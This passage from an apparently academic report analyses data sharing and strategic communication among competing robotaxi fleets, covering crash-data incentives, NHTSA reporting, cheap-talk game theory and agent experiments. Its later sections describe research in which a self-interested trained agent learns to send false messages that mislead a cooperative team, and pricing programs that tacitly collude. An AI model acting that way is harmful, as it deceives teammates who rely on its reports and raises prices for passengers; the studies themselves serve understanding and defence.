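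So far this is the public-good problem from the packet game with more players. Competition makes it worse, because a company whose rivals become safer may lose customers to them. Suppose that each rival that improves takes customers worth d from the sender. The sender now shares only if

b > c + (n − 1)d.

With d = 1, the sender gets 2 − 4 − 4 = −6. Each of the four rivals gets 3 instead of 2, because they gain the customers that the sender loses. The group's net gain is still 6, but the sender's loss has tripled from 2 to 6.

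Competition also changes which remedies work. Without competition, software that made sharing free would solve the problem, since the sender would gain 2. With d = 1, a sender that shares for free still ends up 2 worse off. If all five companies shared equally useful recordings, their customer losses would cancel out and each would again get 6. But a company with much better recordings than its rivals would give away more than it received and might refuse such a deal.

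### Why self-driving companies keep their crash data

For self-driving companies, the fear of helping rivals seems to matter more than the cost of sharing. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people in 2023, each from a different organisation, who worked with data on crashes and near-crashes. All saw benefits in sharing, and one complained that self-driving cars in the San Francisco Bay Area "just collect the same data over and over". Yet none reported using outside crash data to design their own cars.

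The interviewees worried most about what a recording would reveal about the company that made it. They did not regard privacy as a serious obstacle, since most already blurred the faces of people in their recordings, and they thought existing methods could handle the volume of data.

A recording from a car can show how its sensors work, including those on unreleased prototypes, and where its software fails. It may also raise questions of legal fault. The way a company sorts its recordings reveals what it has learned to look for. One engineer's team searched for images of a person lying on the ground, because cyclists and motorcyclists often end up there after a serious collision. A rival that received those recordings with their labels would learn the search method as well as the details of the crashes.

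This knowledge is expensive. One company had built up an in-house team of 600 to 700 people in the US to label its data. The money spent on this team is already gone, so it isn't part of c, the cost of sharing. But it bought the company a lead over other companies, and sharing would give part of that lead away, which raises d. Companies also keep recordings whose value they haven't yet worked out, in case they prove useful.

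Twelve interviews cannot show how common these views are. Sandhaus and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts and suspect these people were more willing than most to talk about company practices. If so, other companies may be even more secretive. The interviewees were also describing their employers' reasons, and executives might give different ones.

Some of the remedies in *My Precious Crash Data* are meant to let companies share information about hazards without sharing their recordings. Companies could describe dangerous situations in a shared simulator without revealing what their sensors saw or how their software responded. They could also use federated learning, in which each company trains a common model on its own data and passes on only the model. Several interviewees said they would be more open to sharing with universities, which bring prestige and do not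 compete for passengers. Sandhaus and colleagues also point to aviation, where competing airlines learn from each other's incidents through reporting systems that avoid punishing those who report.

### What companies must report

A regulator can make silence costly instead of making sharing attractive. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required certain companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on at the time or in the 30 seconds before. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules. A company has five days to report a crash that

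- kills someone or sends someone to hospital,
- sets off an airbag,
- involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or
- leaves a vehicle in need of towing.

Other crashes that damage property go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated car hit something rather than being hit. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year on crashes involving automated driving systems. It publishes the data every month, after removing personal details and information that companies claim as confidential.

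Rivals can learn little from the reports the order requires. Each report consists of a form and a short written account, so it leaves out most of what the car's sensors recorded. Companies don't have to report near-misses, although other companies could learn about a danger from them before anyone gets hurt. Some commenters on the order asked for more detail, but NHTSA replied that requiring reports of near-misses would add to companies' workload. The agency describes the order as an early warning of defects, with research as a secondary purpose.

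Companies also have a reason to report as little as they can. The order does not collect mileage, so a large fleet with a good safety record can look less safe than a small fleet with a poor one. NHTSA compares the reports with police records, news stories and customer complaints, but it declined to add independent verification, partly because this would delay the reports. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the amended 2025 order for not meaningfully addressing under-reporting.

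The 2025 amendment also narrowed the order for cars with driver assistance, in which a human remains responsible. ETSC's *US weakens crash reporting requirements* (2025) explains that companies no longer have to report a crash merely because such a car needed towing. In May 2026, NHTSA sought approval to continue the reporting for three more years and said it planned to turn the order into a regulation. A month later, it withdrew a separate proposal on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

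### A contract that makes understatement unprofitable

Competitors could also agree to exchange data under a contract. But if the contract depends on how much data each company has, a company may gain by declaring less than it holds. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) presents a contract that removes this motive.

In their model, a company with N records has precision P(N), the probability that a customer who visits the company accepts its offer. More records mean higher precision, and higher precision attracts more visitors. In a simple case with two companies, A and B, A's profit is

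[P(N_A) / (P(N_A) + P(N_B))] × P(N_A).

The part in brackets is A's market share. New records raise A's precision, but records that go to B lower A's share.

Suppose A has 64 records, B has 36, and the precision from N records is P(N) = √N/20. Without sharing, A's precision is 0.4 and B's is 0.3. A has four sevenths of the market and a profit of 0.229, while B's profit is 0.129.

The companies might first try a simple pool. Each sends copies of the records it declares to a trusted third party, which passes everything on to both. If both are honest, each ends up with 100 records and a profit of 0.250. But if A declares nothing, it still has its own 64 records and receives B's 36, while B receives nothing. A's profit rises to 0.313. B has the same incentive to declare nothing, and if both do so, neither gains any records.

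The contract gives the company that declares the most records all the records the others declare. Each of the others receives just enough records to keep the ratio of its precision to that company's unchanged. B's precision was three quarters of A's. With all 100 records, A's precision is 0.5, so B needs a precision of 0.375, which takes 56.25 records (the model allows fractions). B therefore receives 20.25 of A's records. Market shares stay the same, and each company's profit rises by 25%.

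| Arrangement | A's records | B's records | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 64 | 36 | 0.229 | 0.129 |
| Pool, both honest | 100 | 100 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Pool, A declares nothing | 100 | 36 | 0.313 | 0.113 |
| Contract, both honest | 100 | 56.25 | 0.286 | 0.161 |
| Contract, A declares 49 | 100 | 62.4 | 0.279 | 0.174 |
| Contract, B declares 25 | 89 | 45.8 | 0.275 | 0.141 |

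If A declares 49 records instead of 64, it still receives all 36 of B's. But B now appears closer to A in strength, so the contract gives B more records, and A loses market share. If B declares 25 instead of 36, it appears weaker than it is and receives only 9.8 records instead of 20.25. A also receives fewer records, but this doesn't make up for B's loss.

Colin-Mourre and colleagues prove that the contract is strategyproof, meaning that a company does best by declaring its records truthfully, no matter what the others declare. The theorem assumes that each additional record improves precision by less than the one before, and that companies cannot declare records they don't have, since they must hand over copies. In the underlying model, all records come from the same kind of customers, and companies with equal amounts of data make equally good predictions.

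The researchers tested the contract on hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia, dividing 20,000 records among two to ten imaginary companies. The contract raised profits by between 8% and 68%, with the largest gains where predictions were hard and the companies had similar amounts of data. The measured precision curves did not fully satisfy the theorem's assumption about diminishing returns, so a company could gain by understating its data, but by at most 0.04% if it was the only one. When two companies did so, the largest gain was 1.4%.

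Crash records fit the model less well than hotel bookings. A company may learn a lot from its first recording of a ladder falling off a truck but almost nothing from another recording of a minor rear-end collision. It could hand over thousands of routine recordings, keep the unusual ones, and still satisfy a contract that only counts records. Colin-Mourre and colleagues leave differences in content to future research. Their contract protects a company's market share but not the sensor designs and search methods that interviewees in *My Precious Crash Data* worried about protecting.

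The contract gets A to take part by limiting what B receives, which is a further problem when the data concerns safety. In the example, B gets fewer than a third of A's records, although copying the rest would cost almost nothing. With fewer records, a hotel site makes less accurate recommendations, but a self-driving company could have crashes that the missing records would have helped to prevent. A regulator might still accept the contract if the alternative were no sharing at all, but complete sharing of the most safety-critical records would be better for the public.

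### Information that can keep fares high

Passengers benefit when companies share crash records, but they may lose when companies share information about fares. Suppose two robotaxi companies each earn 10 a day if both charge high fares and 6 a day if both charge competitive ones. A company that undercuts its rival's high fare earns 16 a day until the rival reacts. If the rival notices after a day and both switch to competitive fares, the company gains 6 once and then loses 4 a day, so two days of low fares make the price cut unprofitable. If the rival takes 30 days to notice, the company gains 180, and the price cut becomes unprofitable only if low fares last more than 45 days.

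The faster companies can see each other's fares, the more easily they can keep fares high by threatening to retaliate against any company that cuts its fares. Companies in the repeated routing game used the same kind of threat to keep traffic evenly split, which shortened trips, but here it makes passengers pay more.

Companies may not need an agreement to keep prices high. For the 2020 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in repeated competition. Each program could see the others' past prices. The programs exchanged no other messages, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one program cut its price, the others lowered theirs for a while and then gradually raised them again.

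In a simulation of competing robotaxi fleets, seeing a rival's previous fares had no clear effect on fares or profit. Toft, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Multi-Operator Reinforcement Learning for Joint Pricing and Fleet Rebalancing*, trained two fleets on taxi data from three cities, each with its own learning program set to maximise that fleet's profit. In southern Manhattan, they compared fleets that could see each other's previous fares with fleets that could not. When the programs controlled only fares, both pairs charged about 5% less than the historical taxi fare, while a single company with no rival charged 7% more. The two fleets' combined profit was $18,632 with shared fares and $18,984 without, a difference about as large as the ordinary variation between test runs.

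This is weak evidence that shared fares are harmless. Each simulated run covered a single hour in the evening, with fares changing every three minutes, whereas real companies would compete for years. Toft and colleagues suggest that a rival's fares may be mostly noise to a program that is still learning, because the rival keeps changing its behaviour too. They did not model collusion explicitly, but left it for future work. Still, the result shows that seeing a rival's fares need not lead to high fares, at least under these conditions.

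Regulators cannot easily hide current fares from competitors, because passengers need to see them to compare companies. They can more easily restrict private exchanges between companies about next month's fares or which districts each plans to serve. Passengers do not need this information to choose a ride, but companies could use it to coordinate fares or divide up a city.

Safety messages can leak commercial information as well. A car that broadcasts its position helps nearby cars avoid it, but a rival that collected a fleet's messages across a city could work out where its cars wait and which districts bring it the most passengers. USDOT's *Saving Lives with Connectivity*, the federal plan for V2X, calls for communication that protects personal information. Fleets would need similar protection, such as identifiers that last long enough for other cars to avoid a collision but change too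 often for anyone to follow a vehicle all day.

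## When a rival's message can be believed

Under the data-sharing contract, companies could not declare records they did not have, because they had to hand over copies. Most messages between rivals come without such proof. A robotaxi company can tell a junction that its passenger is late for a flight even if the passenger is in no hurry. Before acting on the message, the receiver has to consider what the company would have sent if the passenger were not late.

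### How much a biased fleet can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much cheap talk can convey when sender and receiver want partly different things. The model fits a fleet that reports its urgency to a junction controller, a roadside computer that decides how much priority each car gets.

The fleet's true urgency, t, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the fleet knows it. The fleet sends a message, and the controller grants a priority, a. The controller wants a to equal t, so its loss is (a − t)². The fleet wants a to equal t + b, so its loss is (a − t − b)². The controller knows the bias, b.

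Let b = 0.1. If the controller believed every number, a fleet with urgency 0.4 would report 0.5 and get what it wants. If the controller subtracted 0.1 from every report, the fleet would report 0.6. Each correction gives the fleet a reason to exaggerate by another 0.1, so exact reports cannot stay credible.

Vaguer messages can. Suppose the fleet sends only "low" or "high" and switches between them at some urgency x. After "low", the controller knows that t lies between 0 and x, and its best response is the midpoint, x/2. After "high", it is (1 + x)/2. A fleet exactly at x must be indifferent between the two messages, or fleets just to one side of x would switch. Its ideal priority, x + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two responses:

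x + 0.1 = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2] = 1/4 + x/2.

This gives x = 0.3, with responses of 0.15 and 0.65. A fleet at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either response, so its loss is 0.0625 whichever message it sends. A fleet at 0.2 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.15, so it truthfully sends "low". It would like slightly more priority than 0.15, but the only other response is 0.65, which is too much.

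Three messages cannot all carry meaning when b = 0.1. The controller responds to each message with the midpoint of its interval. The point halfway between two neighbouring responses must lie b above the boundary between their intervals, so each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it. The three intervals would have lengths ℓ, ℓ + 0.4 and ℓ + 0.8, which add up to more than 1.2 and exceed the whole range. In general, N messages can carry meaning only if 2bN(N − 1) is below 1 (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*).

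The table shows this limit for several biases. The last column compares the controller's average squared error with its error when it receives no message.

| Bias b | Most messages that can carry meaning | Boundaries | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 37% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 100% |

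As the interests of the fleets and the controller diverge, messages become less precise before they become worthless. For two messages, the boundary is at 1/2 − 2b, which reaches zero when b = 1/4. At that point, a fleet with no urgency wants a priority of 0.25, halfway between the 0 it would get by admitting the truth and the 0.5 the controller grants when it has no information. Every fleet with any urgency prefers 0.5, so all of them send the same message and the controller learns nothing.

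Communication can fall short of these upper limits. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) notes that "babbling" is always an equilibrium. If the controller ignores all messages, the fleet has no reason to make them meaningful, and the controller is right to ignore meaningless messages. This holds even when both sides want the same thing.

The model also assumes that a fleet can get more priority than it wants. This is plausible for a large company whose other cars are waiting on the cross street, but less so for a company with one car at the junction. If every fleet wants as much priority as possible, whatever its urgency, they all send whichever message gets the most priority, and cheap talk conveys nothing about urgency.

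A company with two cars at the junction can sometimes convey more than a company with one. Sobel describes work by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh on senders who rank several things instead of rating each one. If the company says that car A is more urgent than car B, the controller can give A a priority of 2/3 and B 1/3, the average values of the higher and lower of two random urgencies. A false ranking would swap these priorities. The company wants the same extra amount for both cars, so its bias doesn't affect which one it wants ranked first, and it does best when the more urgent car gets the higher priority. The ranking is therefore credible even at b = 0.3, when a report about a single car would be uninformative.

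*Noisy talk* shows that, for almost every level of bias in this game, a small amount of random error in the radio channel can also raise welfare. A fleet that sends "low" gets a somewhat more favourable response if the message might be a garbled "high", so more fleets are willing to send "low".

### Signals that cost more to fake

Senders can restore some credibility by using signals that would leave a dishonest sender worse off. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who cannot tell workers who produce 1 from workers who produce 2. A level y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker keeps 1 without education and 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 with it. A more productive worker keeps 1 without it and 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 with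 it. Only the more productive workers study, so the employer pays each worker what they produce, although education adds nothing to output in this example.

The signal works because it is less of a burden for more productive workers. When senders value the response differently, we have to compare what each gains as well as the burden each bears. A fleet cannot show urgency by offering to wait, because waiting is easiest for cars in no hurry. But suppose each company gets ten priority tokens a day and a saved token is worth 3 to it later. The company will spend a token on a car that gains 5 from priority but not on one that gains 1. A charge in money can work the same way. The tokens stop working as a signal if they expire at midnight, because a company with five left at 11 pm loses nothing by spending them on cars in no hurry.

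Even a small cost of lying may make a rival's message believable. *Truth and Deception* (2026) adds costs of deception to a model related to Crawford and Sobel's and finds that, in the equilibrium it studies, messages become fully informative when these costs are small but above zero.

Costly signals can also leave everyone worse off. If half of Spence's workers belong to each group and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone 1.5. With signalling, the less productive workers keep 1 and the more productive keep 1.25. Sobel points out that the waste in the standard solution does not shrink as the less productive workers become rare. If they make up one worker in a hundred, the employer pays everyone 1.99 without signalling. With signalling, the other ninety-nine keep only about 1.5, even at the lowest threshold that separates the two groups.

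### Binding the report in advance

In the two-message equilibrium, the fleet's lack of credibility hurts the fleet itself. Its average loss is the controller's average loss plus b². With b = 0.1, the fleet loses 0.041 on average, but it would lose only 0.01 if it always told the truth and the controller believed it. Before learning its urgency, the fleet would therefore commit to honesty if it could. *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) shows for the same game that a sender who can commit to a reporting rule chooses the truth despite its bias.

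Once the fleet knows its urgency, it is again tempted to misreport it. If its urgency is 0.4, it loses 0.01 by reporting honestly and nothing by reporting 0.5. A promise to be honest is therefore cheap talk unless someone can enforce it. An inspector could install software in the company's system that reads each booking and reports the urgency directly. But the company still enters the bookings, and a later update could change what the software sends.

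A binding rule can still be dishonest. Garrido-Merchán works through an example by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow in which a prosecutor persuades a judge by committing to a deliberately imprecise investigation. The same arithmetic applies to a company that wants priority for all its cars. Suppose 30 of its 100 cars are urgent, and the controller gives priority to any car that is at least 50% likely to be urgent. No cars would get priority without reports, and 30 would with honest reports. But the company can commit to flagging all 30 urgent cars and 30 of the other 70, chosen at random. Half the flagged cars are then urgent, so the controller gives priority to all 60. It knows the exact rule and still makes 30 mistakes, as many as it would with no reports.

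The fleet with b = 0.1 did better by being honest because the controller's errors in either direction hurt it. The company in this example always wants the answer "yes", so it gains from errors in its favour.

Repeated dealings can partly replace a binding rule. With b = 0.1, a lie gains the fleet at most 0.01. If the controller then trusts only "low" and "high", the fleet loses about 0.03 on every later report. So even a fairly impatient fleet does better by being honest, provided the controller would discover a lie. If the controller never learns the true urgency, it can only look for patterns in the reports. Honest reports average 0.5 over time, so a fleet that always added 0.1 would stand out, but one that exaggerated occasionally might not.

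The punishment also hurts the controller, which loses information, so after a lie both sides would gain by skipping it. A fleet that expects this has less to fear from lying. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies agreements that survive this problem. It finds that, in a version of Crawford and Sobel's game, these agreements always give the receiver a larger share of the gain from truth-telling than the sender gets.

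### Claims that others can check

When a claim comes with evidence, such as a timestamped booking, a company can withhold information but cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this case to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom.

Suppose every fleet wants as much priority as possible and can prove its urgency for free. If all fleets stayed silent, the controller would grant each a priority of 0.5, so fleets with urgency above 0.5 show their bookings. The controller then infers that the silent fleets have urgency between 0 and 0.5 and grants them 0.25, so those above 0.25 show their bookings too. This continues until the controller treats silence as proof of no urgency. Checkable claims therefore reveal each fleet's urgency for free, whereas cheap talk would have conveyed nothing here and costly signals would have wasted resources.

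The chain stops early if proof is burdensome. Suppose showing a booking is as bad for a fleet as losing 0.1 in priority. Fleets with an urgency below 0.2 then stay silent, because the controller grants silent fleets a priority of 0.1 and proof would raise theirs by less than another 0.1. The chain also stops early if a fleet may be silent because it cannot send proof. Suppose half the fleets have no equipment for sending it, and the controller cannot tell which. Any fleet with an urgency below 0.41 can then hide among them, and the controller treats every silent fleet as if its urgency were 0.41.

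Sobel adds that sender and receiver must agree on what counts as good news. Crash recordings often don't meet this condition, because a company that withholds one may be hiding either a valuable warning or an embarrassing mistake. The receiver also has to know that the sender had something to disclose. Route verification, which lets an internet network check that a neighbour has the route it announces, avoids some of these difficulties by checking the claim itself instead of interpreting silence.

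### Negotiating agents that ignored cheap talk

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) provided early evidence of how learning agents use binding and non-binding messages. Two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Neither could see how much the other valued each item, and both got nothing if they failed to agree within a random limit of four to ten turns. One channel carried proposals, which were binding because the other agent could accept them and end the game. The other carried strings of symbols that had no fixed meaning and did not commit the sender to anything. The researchers opened one channel, both or neither. When the proposal channel was closed, agents still made proposals, but the other agent had to accept or reject them without seeing them.

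Self-interested agents earned 77% of the highest possible joint reward with no communication channel and 75% with cheap talk. Their cheap-talk messages mostly repeated a single symbol, and one agent or the other tended to take everything. They earned 87% when they could use both cheap talk and proposals, and about the same with proposals alone.

When the agents shared a reward, cheap talk raised their score from 95% to 99%. Cao and colleagues trained a separate program to guess the agents' hidden values from their messages. It guessed the second agent's values correctly 81% of the time when the agents shared a reward and 25% of the time when they were self-interested, against 20% by chance. Proposals were less useful to the agents with a shared reward. With the random turn limit, these agents earned 93%, less than with no channel, and they beat the silent agents only when they had a full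 ten turns.

Cao and colleagues present the failure of cheap talk as what Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts once interests diverge by a finite amount. But under that theory, coarse messages can still work when the divergence is moderate. Two agents that value cherries and peppers differently could both gain from a crude message such as "I mainly want cherries". The experiment shows that these agents did not learn such a code, not that no code could have worked. The agents also had no memory of earlier games, and the researchers suspected that repeated play would make cheap talk more reliable by allowing agents to punish dishonesty.

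Repetition only helps agents that can recognise each other, but recognition can also help a self-interested agent take more from a cooperative partner. In a further experiment, one agent trained with a community of ten partners. In one setting with proposals and a single cooperative partner in the community, a self-interested agent took 81% of what it could have got from that partner when it did not know whom it faced, and 96% when partners had name tags.

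### Testing whether a message changes anything

A message can be informative and still have no effect. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish positive signalling, in which messages relate to what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, in which messages change what the receiver does. They found that most existing measures covered only positive signalling.

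In their experiment, pairs of agents with partly shared interests exchanged messages before each round of a small game whose payoffs kept changing. The messages predicted the sender's next action, as if the agents were announcing their plans. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, so the sender's message could not influence the receiver. In the games with two actions per agent, the score for how well messages predicted actions was still 0.198, compared with 0.202 before. The correlation was a side effect of each agent using the same layers of its neural network to choose both its message and its action. When the two choices were made by separate networks, the score fell to 0.028.

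Lowe and colleagues directly measured how much the receiver responded to messages. They held the situation fixed, tried every possible message and recorded how the receiver's action probabilities changed. The probabilities hardly changed in 89% of the two-action games and almost all of the eight-action games.

Switching off the channel after training is a less reliable test. Neural networks often perform poorly on unfamiliar input, so performance may drop even if the messages carried no information. Lazaridou and Baroni add that the channel's extra capacity may have helped the agents learn even if they never used it to communicate. The direct test is harder to run between competitors. A company can feed altered messages to its own cars in a simulator, but it needs a rival's cooperation to find out whether the rival's cars respond to anything it sends.

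### Language models in the fleet's position

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, as senders in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model received the true state, its own bias and the payoff rule, then sent a message. The biases ranged from 0 to 0.12. At 0.12, the theory allows only two meaningful messages.

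The models instead reported the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver who noticed the pattern could subtract the bias and recover the truth. Asking the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point to laboratory experiments in which people also revealed more than the theory predicts, though they revealed less as interests diverged.

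The models may be less open in real competition. The receiver in this test was a statistical program fitted to each model's messages afterwards. It removed any constant exaggeration, and vagueness would only have increased the sender's loss. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the theory allows, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20–99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four almost never did. Some models can therefore produce the coarse messages the theory describes, but the test does not show whether they would do so unprompted when it benefited them.

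The study also shows that a measurement can miss communication. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval division in 80% of its messages, but the planned analysis counted only two distinct messages. The researchers found the error by reading the messages.

### Fixed neighbours and strangers

Cheap talk can sometimes support cooperation among self-interested agents that keep meeting the same partners. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated 2,500 players who could send a cooperative signal or stay silent. Players then chose whether to give up some of their own payoff to give another player a larger benefit. They usually copied successful neighbours but occasionally picked a strategy at random.

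When players had about four fixed neighbours, cooperation was highest when roughly one update in a thousand was a random choice. The random choices broke up groups of defectors, and cooperators then formed clusters in which they mostly met each other. When anyone could meet anyone, cooperation failed completely without random choices, and adding them barely helped. Internet networks, which often keep the same neighbours for years, resemble the first case. Robotaxis that meet at junctions are closer to the second, unless they can recognise each other's operators.

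The simulations put liars at a disadvantage, however, because players who signalled cooperation and then defected had a reasoning penalty deducted from their payoffs, while those who always signalled and cooperated did not. The dilemmas in the main simulations were also mild. Players who helped gave up at most 23% of the benefit their help produced, compared with two thirds in the packet game.

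## How trained agents learn to send false messages

The self-interested negotiators that Cao and colleagues trained never learned to rely on cheap talk, so false messages could not mislead them. Agents trained as a team on a shared reward are easier to mislead because they have learned to act on whatever their teammates send. Blumenkamp and Prorok put one self-interested agent into such a team. They did not instruct it to lie, and they rewarded it only for its own success at the task.

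### How the agents share what they see

The agents move around a grid with obstacles, and each sees only the squares near it. A neural network called an encoder turns an agent's view into a list of numbers, x, which the agent sends to every agent within range. Each receiver adds up the lists that reach it. Agents also relay these sums, so information arrives from agents that are out of direct range. In simplified form, agent i ends up with the summary

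xᵢH₀ + (sum of the neighbours' lists)H₁ + (sum of the lists relayed over two links)H₂ + …

Each H is a table of learned weights that determines what the agent takes from lists that have travelled that far. A final network turns the summary into a probability for each possible move.

All members of the original team use the same encoder with the same weights, so they interpret each other's numbers correctly. But a receiver adds the lists together, so a single sender can shift the whole summary, and nothing in the design checks whether a list matches what its sender saw.

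### Credit for other agents' reactions

The agents learn by trial and error. For each move, the training program compares the agent's later rewards with what the critic had predicted. The difference is called the advantage, A. If A is positive, the program adjusts the networks to make the move more likely, and if A is negative, it adjusts them to make the move less likely.

For a team of N agents, the program averages the following expression over many moves and adjusts the weights in that direction:

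(A₁ + A₂ + … + A_N) × Σⱼ ∇ log πⱼ.

Here πⱼ is the probability that agent j assigned to the move it made, and ∇ log πⱼ is the change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest. The first bracket credits every move with the whole team's gains.

For the self-interested newcomer, n, the expression becomes

Aₙ × Σⱼ ∇ₙ log πⱼ.

The sum now uses only the newcomer's advantage, and ∇ₙ means that only the newcomer's weights change. But the sum still covers every agent's moves, and teammates' moves depend partly on messages from the newcomer's encoder. The program can therefore change the encoder so that teammates move in ways that increase the newcomer's reward.

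Suppose a teammate at a junction turns left half the time. When it turns left, the newcomer has three more squares to collect and the teammate collects four fewer. A small change in the newcomer's message raises the probability of a left turn from 0.50 to 0.52. The newcomer's expected return rises by 0.02 × 3 = 0.06, so training keeps the change whether or not the message is true. If the newcomer were trained on the team's combined return, the same change would be worth 0.02 × (3 − 4) = −0.02, and training would reverse it, again regardless of whether the message is true.

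### One newcomer in a trained team

Blumenkamp and Prorok used three tasks:

- Coverage: six agents explore a grid of 24 by 24 squares, and an agent earns 1 for each square it enters that no agent has visited before.
- Split coverage: six agents start in the left half of a walled grid and earn points only in the right half, which they reach through a single gap.
- Path planning: sixteen agents cross a small grid laid out like a warehouse. Each earns 1 for every step it spends on its own assigned square. Two agents cannot occupy the same square, and they have to communicate to find out where the others are.

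The researchers first trained a cooperative team. They then replaced one member with a self-interested agent and trained only that agent, keeping the others' networks fixed. Finally, they let the team train again. They also ran a version in which the self-interested agent could not send messages. The table gives the average return per agent.

| Task | Agent | Original team | Newcomer sends messages | Newcomer is silent | Team has retrained |
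|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Team member | 67.1 | 45.6 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| | Newcomer | – | 103.7 | 45.5 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | Team member | 52.9 | 34.8 | 47.5 | 50.8 |
| | Newcomer | – | 90.9 | 27.6 | 10.4 |
| Path planning | Team member | 29.1 | 8.9 | 28.0 | 27.1 |
| | Newcomer | – | 37.7 | 17.8 | 5.6 |

Messages raised the newcomer's return by 128% in coverage, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning. Its teammates trusted the channel and, in each task, earned less than the members of a team trained without communication, whose returns were 63.2, 38.9 and 22.4 respectively.

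The harm to the other agents differed greatly between tasks. In coverage, the newcomer gained 58 by sending messages and its five teammates lost 65 between them, so the messages mostly shifted squares from the teammates to the newcomer. In path planning, it gained 20 while its fifteen teammates lost about 287 in total, more than fourteen times its gain. This is probably because agents in a narrow aisle can block each other, and the time a blocked agent loses does not benefit any other agent.

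Retraining restored most of the team's return but left the newcomer worse off than if it had sent no messages. In the coverage task, its return was 32.9 with messages and 45.5 without them. The team had learned to discount the newcomer's messages, and the newcomer's movements were probably still suited to the way its teammates had behaved before. Only the team learned in this phase, whereas a rival company would respond with new messages. Blumenkamp and Prorok left the case where both sides keep learning to future work.

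### Reading the messages

The messages are lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, so to check whether they were false, the researchers trained another network to reconstruct an agent's observation from its message. The training data were 50,000 observations from cooperative agents and the messages that the encoder had produced from them. The reconstructions matched what the cooperative agents had seen, but those from the newcomer's messages showed a different pattern of visited squares in the coverage tasks and a false destination in path planning.

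A mismatch alone does not prove deception, because the newcomer had its own encoder and might have described its surroundings truthfully in a code that the decoder had never learned. But its teammates had never learned such a code either. The researchers also decoded the summaries that teammates formed after combining their messages, and found that the newcomer had distorted the teammates' picture of which squares were already covered. Its messages therefore had the effect of a false report, whatever they meant inside its own network.

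A control experiment tested whether any newcomer with an unfamiliar encoder would disrupt the team by accident. The researchers put the newcomer alone in one half of a divided grid and the team in the other. The radio links still worked and the training method was the same, but the two sides no longer competed for squares. The newcomer earned the same with and without messages, and the team covered its half as well as before. So the replacement itself did not cause the damage in the main experiment. False messages appeared when the newcomer could gain squares by sending a teammate elsewhere.

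### What a rival company would find harder

The team in the main experiment had never encountered a dishonest sender, and it could not adapt while the newcomer learned. In the coverage task, the newcomer trained for 40 million steps, twice as many as the original team. A robotaxi company could not expect its rivals to leave their software unchanged for that long.

The newcomer's messages were also continuous numbers, so the training program could work backwards through a teammate's network to calculate how each change in a message would alter the teammate's choices. Rival companies would not give each other this access. Without it, each agent has to learn from its own reward alone, as Lazaridou and Baroni explain for agents that exchange discrete symbols. A company could still discover that some message clears the road ahead of its cars, but only by trying many messages and observing the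 results.

Receivers that learn alongside the sender can also limit how much it lies. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) trained a sender to advise a receiver whose interests partly differed from its own. When the receiver could see little for itself, the sender typically recommended only what suited itself. When the receiver could see more, the advice served it more often, though this became less common as their interests diverged further. The receiver still learned to use the advice to raise its own reward. A self-driving car with good cameras is therefore harder to exploit than an agent that sees only a few squares around it and depends on messages for the rest.

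Finally, only one agent in the experiment deviated. Its false reports worked because the other messages were true and the team had good reason to rely on them. If every member had followed its own reward from the beginning, the team might never have developed a code that any of them could exploit. The experiment is therefore a better model of a company joining an established, honest system than of a market in which all companies have been rivals from the start.

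### Comparing a message with its neighbours

A receiver that cannot retrain against each new liar may still notice that a message is inconsistent with the others. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) presents a filter based on the fact that nearby agents see much of the same area, so their messages should agree. The filter estimates how likely the received messages would be if all the senders were truthful, and how likely if one of them was not. Each receiver uses this comparison to calculate its confidence in each sender, and gives less weight to messages it doubts.

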